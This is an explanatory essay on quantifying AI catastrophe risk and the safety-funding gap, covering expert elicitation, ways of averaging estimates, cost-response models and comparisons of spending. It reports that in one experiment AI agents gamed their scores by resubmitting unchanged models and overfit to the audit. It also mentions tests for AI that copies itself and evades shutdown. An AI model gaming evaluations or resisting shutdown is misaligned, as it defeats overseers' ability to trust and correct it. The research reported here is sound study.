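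The method suits questions where the future resembles the past. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions, then asked the same experts about future changes. The method's record is fairly good. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a review of 45 studies in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But the review favoured the method by scoring it with its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. When Abigail Colson and Cooke later held back some of the questions for testing, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

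Seed questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe because nobody has answers to questions about how often advanced AI has escaped control and killed people. An organiser could instead ask about the speed of AI progress, and such questions can reveal forecasting errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

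This is good evidence that the experts underestimated progress in programming. It is much weaker evidence about their judgement of danger, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a capable system would harm anyone. Ten questions about ten programming tests could also provide little more information than one, because a single better model would raise all ten scores. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of dependence, but the correction would still leave us without questions about catastrophe that have known answers.

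### Combining four answers

Suppose four equally credible experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The obvious way to combine them is the arithmetic mean:

$$\frac{0.1\% + 1\% + 10\% + 50\%}{4} \approx 15.3\%$$

The other common choice is the geometric mean of odds. A probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 50% has odds of 1 and 10% has odds of 1 to 9. We multiply the four odds together, take the fourth root and turn the result back into a probability:

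$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.0326 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{0.0326}{1.0326} \approx 3.2\%$$

Given the same four answers, a company with a 5% risk limit would be far over the limit by the first method and within it by the second. The choice of average therefore matters, as it does for the AI Safety Index's letter grades.

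The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the four experts is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. There is then a one-in-four chance that the risk is 50%, which alone adds 12.5 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all four are estimating the same quantity and each one's errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, because high and low errors then tend to cancel.

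The geometric mean also gives the same result whether we combine the experts' answers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose we see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so every expert's odds rise tenfold. The geometric mean goes from 3.2% to 24.6% in either order, but the arithmetic mean gives 64% if we combine first and 38% if we update first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each expert gets, because the expert who said 50% was the least surprised by it. With the weights adjusted, both orders give 64%.

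Each method has its own weakness, as changing one answer at a time makes clear:

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 15.3% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 27.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes if a sceptic answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean changes much more, and a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer. The median is stable in both cases, but it discards what the most and least worried experts believe. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one participant defends the geometric mean of odds as the default for AI risk but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for the arithmetic mean too. Without a reason to prefer one account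 of why the experts disagree, it is more honest to publish both means along with the individual answers.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

A single figure doesn't show how widely people disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding people who said zero.

The tournament's participants had already exchanged arguments, so in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive approach, bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

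They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether outside evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go badly wrong.

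More discussion is therefore unlikely to get experts to agree on a baseline risk soon. Their agreement would also be weak evidence if they had learned from the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes reports of the survey itself, so their answers may be closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

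Even a well-run panel's spread of answers can be misreported. The institute asked another panel which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) would best match reality, and published the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that these are different, because rapid progress can be the closest of the three descriptions without everything in it coming true. According to the commenter, the institute agreed to correct the report.

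### Building the estimate from steps

Analysts can also divide a catastrophe into steps and ask experts about each one. The French non-profit SaferAI sets out a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applies it to computer crime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios and estimate the harm from each without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would change each part of the scenario. They link the parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total harm.

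A simplified scenario shows how the pieces combine. The figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attacks per group per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million | × 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $144 million | × 2.9 |

Each change looks modest, but together they almost triple the damage. Critics can also use the model to identify exactly which number they dispute, and a specialist in ransomware can estimate an attack's success rate without having a view about humanity's future. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) addresses the most important link for AI, from a test score to a change in risk.

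Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are unrelated, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. If all the experts share the same bias, the total is wrong by a factor of 16. SaferAI also had language models stand in for experts, which makes it easier to fill in hundreds of values but raises the risk of shared bias. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies such simulated panels, mentions an earlier experiment in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

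Estimates of computer crime have a baseline, because police and insurers keep records of past attacks. A model of human extinction relies on a chain of events that have never happened, and splitting the risk into steps can make it look too small. Suppose an analyst thinks catastrophe requires six steps and gives each an 80% chance. The product is 26%. But each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and once five things have gone wrong, the sixth is probably more likely. If each step has a 95% chance, the product is 74%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the estimate leaves out any route the analyst hasn't thought of.

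In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses conditional probabilities whose plausible values differ by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He concludes that means are misleading. He has a point if the aim is to describe the most likely kind of world, but the mean is still hard to avoid when deciding how much to spend on protection. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%, we probably live in the safer world, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 8%.

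### Whether policy should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of human extinction by AI, and find none adequate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the physics of orbits, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which they regard as speculation that gains false authority from being written as a number.

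Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, a forecaster who says 1% scores 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen. Someone could say 1% for every rare disaster, overstate each risk a thousandfold and still have an excellent score. They think a government needs better grounds than a forecasting record before it restricts what people may build. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

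Much of this criticism is right. Nothing in the surveys or the tournament shows that anyone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.1% one. But the criticism applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is tiny. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because we can check who predicts AI progress well. We can check forecasts of test scores and accidents this way, but not forecasts of extinction.

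Governments have to decide whether to adopt safety measures even when they can't know the probability of a disaster, and each decision implies something about that probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, so the measure is worth its cost if the attack has at least a 0.2% chance of happening. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. It could have other reasons to refuse, such as doubts about whether the measure would work or is legal, but it should give those reasons instead of saying that the probability can't be known.

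The reply requires only a view on whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, not a precise estimate. Aryeh Englander, a risk researcher whose views appear in a newsletter by the AI critic Gary Marcus, wants analysts to work out the probability at which a decision would change before they estimate the risk. If the four experts who said 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% were advising on the $10 billion measure, three would support it and one would not. If it cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.002% and all four would support it, so nobody would need to choose an average. The cheaper measure is close to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Applying the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month would require a far more precise estimate.

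## How much risk a given effort removes

The last example assumes that the $10 billion measure halves the risk of an attack. Working out a budget from a tolerated risk requires a similar figure for every level of spending, which the response function $R(E)$ provides. Nobody has measured this function for AI, so each analyst assumes a shape. Jones's exponential curve makes the first dollar the most effective. But if a safeguard protects nobody until it is finished, spending achieves nothing until there is enough to complete it. The assumed shape can therefore determine whether a budget looks ample or useless.

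### Problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose cost people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and describing human values concretely. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could roughly estimate its cost.

He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty $D$. Spending less than $D$ achieves nothing, and spending $D$ solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows $D$ beforehand, the expected chance of success rises gradually with spending. Cotton-Barratt suggests that we are in this position when no tenfold range of costs has more than about a 30% chance of containing the answer. He then treats every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty $a$ and a highest plausible difficulty $b$ as equally likely. The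 chance of success at effort $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

Suppose that making advanced AI safe could cost anything from $1 billion to $10 trillion, and that the cost is equally likely to fall within each of the four factors of ten in that range. Each tenfold increase in spending across the range then adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the spending is enough.

| Total effort | Chance that the problem is solved | Gain from the next $1 billion, in points |
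|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 25% | about 1 |
| $100 billion | 50% | about 0.1 |
| $1 trillion | 75% | about 0.01 |
| $10 trillion | 100% | 0 |

The formula gives the budget needed to meet a risk limit. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the problem unsolved and zero with it solved, keeping the risk to 5% requires a 50% chance of success, which costs $100 billion. Keeping it to 1% requires a 90% chance of success, which costs about $4 trillion, or 40 times as much.

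These budgets depend heavily on the top of the range. If solving the problem would cost at most $100 billion, meeting the 1% limit would require only $63 billion. Someone who thinks companies will make their systems controllable for commercial reasons would put most of the range below what companies already spend, and would see little need for more. The formula can't settle who is right because its starting point is each person's beliefs about the difficulty.

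After a failed effort, a funder can be more pessimistic about solving the problem and still have a better reason to pay for the next step. Before any money is spent, the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches $100 billion is 50%. If the field spends $10 billion without success, the total required must lie between $10 billion and $10 trillion, and the chance of success by $100 billion falls to 33%. But the next billion adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success, up from the 1.0 expected at the start, because totals below $10 billion have been ruled out and the probability is spread over a narrower range.

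The return on a donation also depends on what others will do. Cotton-Barratt stresses comparing what happens with the extra investment to what happens without it. If other funders will bring the total to $100 billion anyway, a donor who adds $10 billion raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. The same $10 billion would raise it from zero to 25% if nobody else contributed.

The flat distribution fits badly when part of the cost is known. If a solution also requires $50 billion of routine work, such as testing every model in use, no smaller budget can succeed. A known but expensive method sets an upper limit, because solving the problem need not cost more than using that method. AI safety may also consist of many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt extends the analysis to whole research fields, where some problems are easy and others very hard. He expects roughly logarithmic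 returns there too, but solving half of a field's problems may remove some of the risk, unlike partial progress on a single all-or-nothing problem.

### A laboratory that learns as it builds

Gan's model covers 18 months at one AI laboratory, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and assumes gradual learning. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

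The central quantity is the *hazard*, the probability per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the risk of running models at their current capability for a month, and it rises as they become more capable. $v$ is the pace of progress, and $k$ is the risk that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Every later hazard halves each time $S$ grows by 0.69, which takes the lab about eight months at full speed. If the hazards over the whole period add up to $H$, the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

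Gan assumes that half of the full-speed rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

More compute for safety means less for customers or for capability research. Gan's regulator minimises the risk while keeping the loss to customers within a *service budget*, measured against the value they would have received over the 18 months. The main case allows a loss of 11.5%, or about two months of average service. If the lab takes all the extra safety compute from customers and keeps its shares constant, safety gets 14.8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it concentrates the safety work early, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss to customers.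 In that case, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Starting early works better because early knowledge reduces almost all the later hazard, and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still weak.

| Loss to customers | Risk if customers supply all the extra safety compute | Risk if the lab may also slow capability research |
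|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

The last column assumes that customers can use all the compute freed when capability research ends. The first 11.5% that customers give up lowers the risk by 24 points, the next 23% lowers it by 15 more, and a further 35% lowers it by only six. At that stage, slowing capability research is a much better source of safety compute than taking more from customers.

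None of these percentages was measured. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with its guess that a more careful approach could lower the risk to 40%. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve this reduction, then calculated how productive safety research had to be for the pause to do so. The 51% result follows from those guesses and the assumed shape of the hazard.

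The early safety work also cuts the total hazard by a little under half at other starting points. It lowers a full-speed risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. A sceptic who starts at 5% could therefore accept the rest of the model and conclude that giving up a ninth of customer services lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points instead of 24.

Two of the assumptions matter even more. The first is that the danger ends when the lab reaches its final level of capability. In a version of the model where the danger continues, one plan that meets the same service budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The second is that the lab learns from safety research. If it learns nothing, moving compute from capability research to safety research raises the risk, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level.

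### When to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who can save money for later or spend it on research and on influence over the companies that build AI. Research and influence together make up the world's preparedness. The probability that things go well rises along an S-shaped curve with preparedness when AGI arrives, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and the gains shrink again near the top.

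The calculations for different starting budgets show the effect of the S-shape. The model's score is roughly the probability of success, discounted for delay and other dangers.

| Starting money | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 1.3 points |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 4.8 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 22.5 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 35.1 points |

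Cotton-Barratt's formula would give the same gain for every tenfold increase in spending. In this model, each tenfold increase gives a larger gain than the last, although the gain per dollar still falls.

The S-shape also explains why the best spending rate depends on when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer find that if safety is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of its money a year when the median arrival date is 2030, but only about 5–7% when it is 2050, because it does better to save until it can spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If safety is easy, the rate falls less, from about 25% to 15%. They estimate that actual spending in 2022 was no more than 3% a year and conclude that this was too low in nearly every case.

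They emphasise that the inputs are their own guesses and invite readers to change them. One guess was that the community's capital would grow by 20% a year at first. FTX, whose foundation they named among the main funders, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Their model also assumes that the funder can use influence to make AGI's arrival safer but not to delay it.

They also consider a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in the final six months, the score rises by 36%. This gain depends on somebody recognising the alarm and on researchers being able to use the money at once. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a similar objection to Google's safety plan, because the plan relies on having enough time to find mitigations after dangerous capabilities emerge.

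In *Plans A, B, C, and D*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measures effort by political will and lead time, and estimates the risk at different levels of each. Lead time is how long a careful developer can spend on safety before less careful rivals catch up. The scenarios range from one in which governments agree to slow down together, giving researchers extra years, to one in which the leading company shows little interest in the danger and a few worried employees do what they can. The estimates are his own judgements, but they make it possible to compare political work with research.

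In an invented example, the risk is 10% under an international agreement and 50% in a rushed race, and the race is 90% likely. A campaign that makes the agreement two percentage points more likely lowers the total risk by 0.8 points. A research programme that cuts the risk in the race from 50% to 49% lowers the total by 0.9 points. The two effects are nearly equal, and a small change in any of the guesses would reverse their order.

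### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what safety work can achieve for a known amount of effort. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working within a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The behaviours included deception, seeking power and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), as well as social bias and privacy violations, which have less to do with catastrophe.

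For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way of retraining a small language model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted it for scoring. Each test measured what share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result the method closed. The score averaged these shares across three to five tests in a way that penalised neglecting any of them. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

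According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved results on a test that the agents had never optimised for, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' average of 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

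The contest was also uneven, because the researchers submitted one idea and never saw a score, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say the comparison is not direct. The agents were still much cheaper. Five agents at $4 an hour cost at most $960 for each failure, not counting the training hardware, while the human researchers cost up to about $4,800 for each at $150 an hour.

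In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released model. But the agent had spent those hours improving its score on the same kind of automated audit used to measure the final result, so the 65% figure probably overstates the improvement.

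A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent could hide its cheating better.

The experiment measures how effort changes test scores, but a response function must also relate test scores to risk. Suppose an agent closes 80% of the gap on every failure that has a good test, and the risk from those failures falls by the same proportion. A 10% risk of catastrophe would then fall to 6% if those failures account for half of it, but only to 9.2% if they account for a tenth. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the most dangerous failures may be the hardest to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and that they did not check whether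 the improvements last through further extensive training. The paper's title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the evidence better than the blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Whether the field can absorb billions

A field's *absorptive capacity* is the amount of money it can use well in a given period. This limit now matters in practice because so much money is on offer. The Counterfactual, a blog, puts the OpenAI Foundation's shares at $180 billion and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. It argues that research cannot absorb billions because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, but that media campaigns and politics could, because people in those industries already know how to spend large sums.

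Grantmakers are also in short supply. The whole field has 30 to 60 of them, by the blog's count. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. One of its grantmakers reported that the team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, with no apparent drop in their quality. If he is right, returns had not begun to fall over that range, and the team could have used more money with more staff. But he was judging his own team's grants, and most of their effects on risk can't be observed.

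Research may be able to absorb more money than the blog allows for, if agents can do the work. At $4 an hour, $1 billion buys 250 million agent-hours, enough to run about 28,500 agents continuously for a year, but it is less clear what they would work on. In the August experiment, the agents tended to converge on one training method for each failure, and exploring a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores. Thousands more agents on the same ten failures might mostly repeat each other's work. Somebody would have to find new problems and build trustworthy tests for them, which the experiment relied on people to do.

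The case for politics has the opposite weakness. A campaign can certainly spend $1 billion, but the spending may not reduce risk. The blog's own example is a documentary about AI that had an Oscar-winning director and rave reviews but sold about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The blog attributes this to the film's distribution and calls for productions designed for streaming services. Another possibility is that the public isn't very interested, since voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues in a spring 2026 poll that the blog cites.

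Opponents can also respond to safety lobbying. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while one of the main safety lobbying groups spent $310,000. With a gap that wide, the first few million dollars of additional safety spending might have a large effect. But the industry might also match any increase, and Cook and Corlouer assume in their model that influence becomes more expensive as competition grows.

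A reader of the blog suggested finding out by asking a funder for $1 million to test messages, then returning in six months with a plan for $100 million. Such a trial could measure how public opinion responds to spending. The effects of opinion on law and of law on risk would still be guesses, but the funder would at least learn whether the campaign fails to change opinion.

### Why more money does not replace time

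Some research steps have to be done in order. Suppose a safety programme takes 100 people 36 months, of which 12 months are sequential steps and 24 months are work that can be divided among more people. With 200 people it takes 24 months, and with 1,000 it takes 14.4. It can't take less than 12 months, however many people work on it. If dangerous systems are due in ten months, the programme will be finished in time only if those systems are delayed, whatever its budget.

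Gan's model implies that a lab has to raise safety's share of compute ninefold, from 5% to 45%, to learn in one month what it would otherwise learn in two. The lab could instead stay at 5% and take the second month, but it would then be running dangerous models for longer.

Newcomers also need time to gain experience. A company can double its safety budget in a day, but not its number of people with five years' experience. Cook and Corlouer allow for research becoming more expensive as it accumulates, because newcomers take longer to catch up and progress depends on a few problems that few people can solve. They also allow for it becoming cheaper, if early results break a large problem into pieces that many people can work on. In their model, it is best to spend faster in both cases than when the two effects cancel. They did not expect this result for the case where progress depends on a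 few people, and they left the explanation to later work.

Agents partly relieve the shortage of people, but researchers still have to wait for some experiments to finish. The August experiment was quick because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works on its own for days, so testing a fix once might take a week. They worry that safety research would then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same concern about whether safety work can keep pace as AI helps build its successors.

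Different kinds of effort can also depend on each other. A perfect method for detecting deception does nothing if companies don't use it. Companies adopt some safety methods because customers want them or their own staff insist, so The Counterfactual goes too far when it argues that every technical advance is optional until a law requires it. But when research and influence are both necessary, the scarcer one limits the result. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field already had far more research than influence, so when one can't replace the other, their model allocates a large share of spending to influence.

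### Risk that no budget removes

Some of the risk may not respond to safety effort at all. Jones's model includes risk that money can't remove, which he sets at half the total in his baseline. Cotton-Barratt points out that some individual problems will turn out to be impossible to solve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no method can make a very powerful AI system safe, and that otherwise the earlier range of $1 billion to $10 trillion applies. Even spending $10 trillion then gives only an 80% chance of success. If the risk without this research is 10%, research can lower it to 2% but no further, so research alone can't meet a limit of 1%.

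Safety research at a careful company also does little about a careless rival, or about a government that uses an obedient system to do harm. Treaties, export controls or law enforcement may reduce these dangers. Whether the dangers count as removable depends on which of these measures count as effort, so an analyst who reports a floor on risk should say what kind of effort it applies to.

A funder would learn something about the floor as money was spent without success. In the same example, the chance that the problem is impossible starts at 20%, rises to 33% if the field spends $100 billion without solving it, and reaches 50% after $1 trillion. But a failure can also mean that researchers chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who has to come up with approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is. If the whole trillion went into variations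 on one idea, failure would be strong evidence against that idea but much weaker evidence that the problem is impossible.

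## Calculating the gap and planning with it

Anyone who has chosen a threshold and counted the present effort can calculate the gap between them. On one set of 2026 figures, that gap ranges from zero to more than a thousandfold.

| Threshold for "enough" | Present level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion a year | $1.8 billion, expected from philanthropists in 2026 | 170-fold |
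| Jones's average best budget, 8.1% of US GDP | The same $1.8 billion | 1,350-fold |
| The best budget in a third of Jones's simulations, which is zero | The same $1.8 billion | None |
| A third of staff at four AI companies | 373 of about 11,000 people | 10-fold |
| A third of research compute | 6% at Anthropic | 5.6-fold |
| A quarter of all compute | About 3–4% at Anthropic | 6- to 8-fold |
| A grade of B for existential safety | D+ at Anthropic | 1.7 grade points |
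| At most 1% existential risk per company per month | No agreed estimate | Unknown |

Averaging these rows would make no sense because they measure different things. The 170-fold gap compares a share of one country's economy with grants made worldwide, and it leaves out what the companies spend. The tenfold gap is based on headcount, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for a third of research budgets. The headcount also includes all 11,000 employees, some of whom do no research. If half of them do research, safety has 6.8% of the research staff and the gap is fivefold, close to the result for research compute.

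The compute row gives a range because we don't know how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. If half does, safety gets 3% of the total. Gan reports from Anthropic's share filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If all the rest had gone to research, safety would have had 4.4% of the total, but the rest also includes free users and internal use.

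If the zero in the third row is right, philanthropists are spending $1.8 billion too much. Jones's model also gives zero at his baseline risk of 1% once its units are made consistent, so the third row is not a fringe case.

### What the risk ceiling still needs

To fill in the last row, an assessor would need each company's current monthly risk. The gap would then be in units of risk, so a company would still need to know how much safety research would close it.

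In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates the gap for one AI laboratory under assumed values. Risk is capped at close to 1% a month, and no advance may arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes the lab. Without any safety research, the lab's strongest model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk by the end of the period, so safety knowledge has to halve the risk 5.8 times. With all the lab's compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The lab has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows.

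That looks feasible, but it depends on how productive safety research is. If it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough even if the lab did nothing else. He points out that nobody has measured this productivity in units of risk, so the row needs a response function as well as a better estimate of present danger.

### The claim that safety is underfunded a thousandfold

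In October 2025, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* put the gap at 3,000 to 15,000 times present spending. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. The post took its threshold from Jones, at 1–8% of US GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. For present effort, it used an estimate of worldwide spending in 2024, "just over $100m".

The top of that range contains an error. If 1% of GDP is $290 billion, then 8% is $2.3 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is only about 5%. In Jones's simulations, the best budget averaged 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but he doesn't give those two figures as a range for the right budget.

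Newer counts of the effort change the result far more than correcting the slip does.

| Threshold | Effort counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $290 billion, 1% of US GDP | $100 million, the post's figure for 2024 | 2,900 |
| $290 billion | $550 million, traced to philanthropists in 2025 | 530 |
| $300 billion | $1.8 billion, expected from philanthropists in 2026 | 170 |
| $300 billion | $2.4 billion, adding two government institutes and Anthropic's safety compute | 120 |
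| $1.1 trillion, 1% of world GDP | The same $2.4 billion | 450 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from different counts, so only part of the fall from 2,900 to 530 reflects new money. The $2.4 billion includes a rough estimate of $540 million a year for Anthropic, which assumes that research uses half of the company's compute.

With a threshold of $300 billion, the gap is more than a thousandfold only if the world spends less than $300 million, and Anthropic alone probably spends more than that on compute for safety research. With Jones's 8.1% average as the threshold, the gap is still about a thousandfold after adding spending by the government institutes and Anthropic. The headline was therefore defensible for the 8.1% average but is now out of date for the $300 billion threshold.

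The final row of the table corrects a mismatch that works in the opposite direction, which is that the post compared worldwide effort with an American threshold. Its author explained in a comment that Jones had counted only American lives because governments usually assess policies that way. If every country should spend 1% of its GDP, the gap is nearly four times as large. But poorer countries are willing to pay less to reduce risk, so the American percentage probably overstates what they would choose to spend.

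Jones also counts income lost by going slower as mitigation, but none of these totals include it. If one company gave up $5 billion of income by delaying a model for safety reasons, counting that loss would raise the effort from $2.4 billion to $7.4 billion and reduce the gap from 120-fold to about 40-fold. Because the ratio depends so heavily on what is counted, it is a poor guide to how many people or dollars to add.

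### How three uncertain numbers combine

The thresholds are uncertain too, because each is a product of uncertain factors. For example, the value of a hypothetical American safety programme depends on three such factors, each with tenfold uncertainty.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without the programme | 0.3% | 3% |
| Share of that risk the programme removes | 1% | 10% |
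| Value of preventing one expected death | $1 million | $10 million |

With 340 million Americans, the three low values give a benefit of about $10 billion and the three high values give $10 trillion. That is a thousandfold range, but the spread of the product is narrower if the errors are independent. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the widths of the three ranges in orders of magnitude, and let each range have a 90% chance of containing the truth. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width of the product's 90% range is

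$$w = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2} = \sqrt{1 + 1 + 1} \approx 1.73$$

The top of the product's 90% range is therefore $10^{1.73}$, or about 54, times the bottom. The benefit has a median of about $320 billion and a 90% range from $44 billion to $2.4 trillion. The mean is about $670 billion, because the high values pull it up more than the low ones pull it down. If two analysts agree on every input but one reports the mean and the other the median, the first will report about twice the benefit.

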